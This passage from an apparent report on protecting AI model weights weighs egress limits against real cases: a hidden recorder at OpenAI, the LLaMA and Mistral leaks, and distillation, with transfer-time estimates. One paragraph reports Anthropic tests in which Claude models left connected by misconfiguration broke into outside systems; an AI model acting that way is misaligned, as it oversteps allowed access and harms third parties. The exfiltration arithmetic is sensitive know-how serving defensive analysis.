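xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of encouraging xAI's staff to take secrets with them. The same judge dismissed that case twice, the second time for good, because asking applicants about their past work is a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets, as Konduparty (2026) reports. The dismissal concerned OpenAI's conduct and left open what Li had copied.

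### A recorder at OpenAI, and data carried out by hand

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a hidden recorder on about September 30, roughly two days after it was installed, in a conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans. Prosecutors also allege that OpenAI's security staff found a similar device in a bag the engineer had left in another room, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The engineer is presumed innocent, and the defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

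Egress controls could not have helped here, because the spoken information was never on a server and a recorder collected by hand sends no packets. Even if sent over a network, eight hours of recorded meetings would take up less than half a gigabyte. Employees found the device when they looked behind a television, and camera footage then linked it to a suspect.

DiMolfetta and Croxton reported that researchers called for tighter access limits, but such limits would also need to be enforced. According to the complaint, the engineer already had no authority to enter the room. OpenAI apparently had no lock or guard that enforced this rule every time.

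In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed four tests in which a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated Claude models connected to the internet, where they broke into real outside systems. Nobody stole weights in these tests, but they show that a developer has to check that isolation works, for example by trying to reach an outside address from inside the network.

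A thief can also carry weights out of a building on a portable drive. Copying 1 terabyte to a drive at 500 megabytes a second takes 33 minutes, while sending it through a connection capped at 10 megabits a second takes more than nine days. The firewall's byte counters would show nothing unusual during the copying. Tighter network limits give a thief with access to the building more reason to try a drive.

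The defences are physical: servers without usable ports, locked cages, searches at the door, and a second person present whenever anyone works on a machine that holds weights. Authorised drives need similar care. The draft SL5 standard moves large transfers from the network to encrypted drives under guard, so drives full of weights will regularly pass through the door. Staff must account for every drive, including broken and retired ones, just as a gateway tracks every byte. If the keys travel separately, a thief who takes only the drive cannot read the weights.

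### Weights leaked after the developer shared them

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a full copy. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files spread through a peer-to-peer network, in which everyone who downloads a file can also pass it on. At 16 bits per parameter, the four models total about 236 gigabytes.

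The Mistral leak was smaller. In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and others noticed that it behaved like one from the French developer Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had distributed quite openly.

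An egress limit on Meta's or Mistral's own servers would not have prevented either leak. The transfers to researchers and customers were authorised, so staff would have entered them as exceptions in advance. The unauthorised copying came later, from machines that neither company controlled.

The recipients could have used such a limit. The largest leaked Mistral file stored each parameter in about 5 bits and was roughly 44 gigabytes. Sending it out under a cap of 1.25 megabytes a second would take almost ten hours, and the transfer would cross a threshold of 100 megabytes an hour within the first two minutes. But a university or a small company that receives a model for testing is unlikely to have an isolated zone for it, and the employee who tests the model may also administer the computer.

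The Mistral file supports the advice from RAND and from Brown and colleagues to plan for smaller copies. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would have been 140 gigabytes. The leaked version was less than a third of that size, and people still found it good enough to use.

The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each of 100 recipients had a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be

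1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The 1% is an invented figure, but the calculation shows why careful selection of recipients doesn't help much once there are many of them. Developers can avoid this risk by offering access only through an API. If customers insist on running a model themselves, the developer can mark each copy to trace leaks. Mensch said that the leaked Mistral file carried a watermark, but not whether the company used it to identify the customer. A watermark can't undo a leak. It can discourage an employee who expects to lose their job over one, but a recipient who gave a false name has little to fear from it.

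### Distillation: legitimate answers, no stolen weights

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned about distillation by six China-based companies. They named Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the targets, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation works quite differently from stealing a weight file, although news reports often call it theft.

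Training on a rival model's answers produces a new model with its own weights, which may differ from the original in size and layout. The new model learns mainly the skills that the questions covered. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole original model, including abilities the questions didn't cover.

Ten million answers of 4 kilobytes each add up to 40 gigabytes. For a service that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day, that is 4% of one day's output. If a company collects these answers by spreading its questions over 10,000 accounts and 30 days, each account receives about 33 answers a day, no more than an enthusiastic customer might.

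Egress controls would let these answers through because they are ordinary replies to customers. Even inference verification would pass them, since the model did produce them. An upload limit low enough to block 40 gigabytes a month would also shut out all other customers.

Useful defences focus on customers instead of servers. A developer can check who its customers are, set quotas for each account, and look for groups of accounts that ask suspiciously similar or systematic questions. A gateway's byte counts for each customer can help with this. Keeping a model's hidden reasoning inside the data centre, which Greenblatt suggested to save bandwidth, also leaves a distiller with less to learn from.

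A developer can't reliably judge its egress firewall by whether rivals are catching up, because a competitor could improve its model rapidly through distillation without stealing the developer's weights.

### The cases against the controls

The xAI, OpenAI and distillation rows describe allegations.

| Case | What left, and roughly how much | Who took it | How long it went unnoticed | What exposed it | Would an egress limit or volume threshold have acted? |
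|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Over 2,000 pages of documents; 2 gigabytes at most | An engineer | Over 18 months | A later upload | No, though a check on whose storage received the files might have |
| xAI, 2025 | Confidential files, reportedly the whole code base; size unclear | An engineer | 17 days | Routine review of logs | Only if the files were large; a block on personal storage would have |
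| OpenAI, 2026 | Possibly recordings of meetings | An engineer | About 2 days | Staff found the device | No |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights; about 236 gigabytes | Unknown | At most about a week | Public posting | Not at Meta; yes at a recipient that had one |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights; about 44 gigabytes for the largest file | A customer's employee | Unknown | Public posting | Not at Mistral; yes at a customer that had one |
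| Distillation, 2026 | Answers to customers; amount unclear | Six companies | Unclear | Warning by US agencies | No |

None of the six is a confirmed theft of weights that a leading developer had kept private. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. If each successful theft had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance that five thefts all stayed secret (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The chance of a theft becoming public may well be lower for intelligence services, which have strong reasons to hide it.

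A table like this can't include thefts that went undetected or that a company discovered but never disclosed. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone posted the files publicly. The three engineers became known because their employers found evidence and could identify a suspect within reach of an American court. Cases that surface in these ways are bound to involve insiders and indiscreet leakers more often than foreign hackers, whatever the real proportions.

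Successful defences are also missing from the public record, since a developer would have little reason to announce that a bandwidth cap had persuaded a thief to give up or that a quarantine had cut off a transfer after 100 megabytes. There is no public sign in any of these cases that someone tried to send a large weight file through a capped connection, so the calculated theft times have not been tested against a known real attack.
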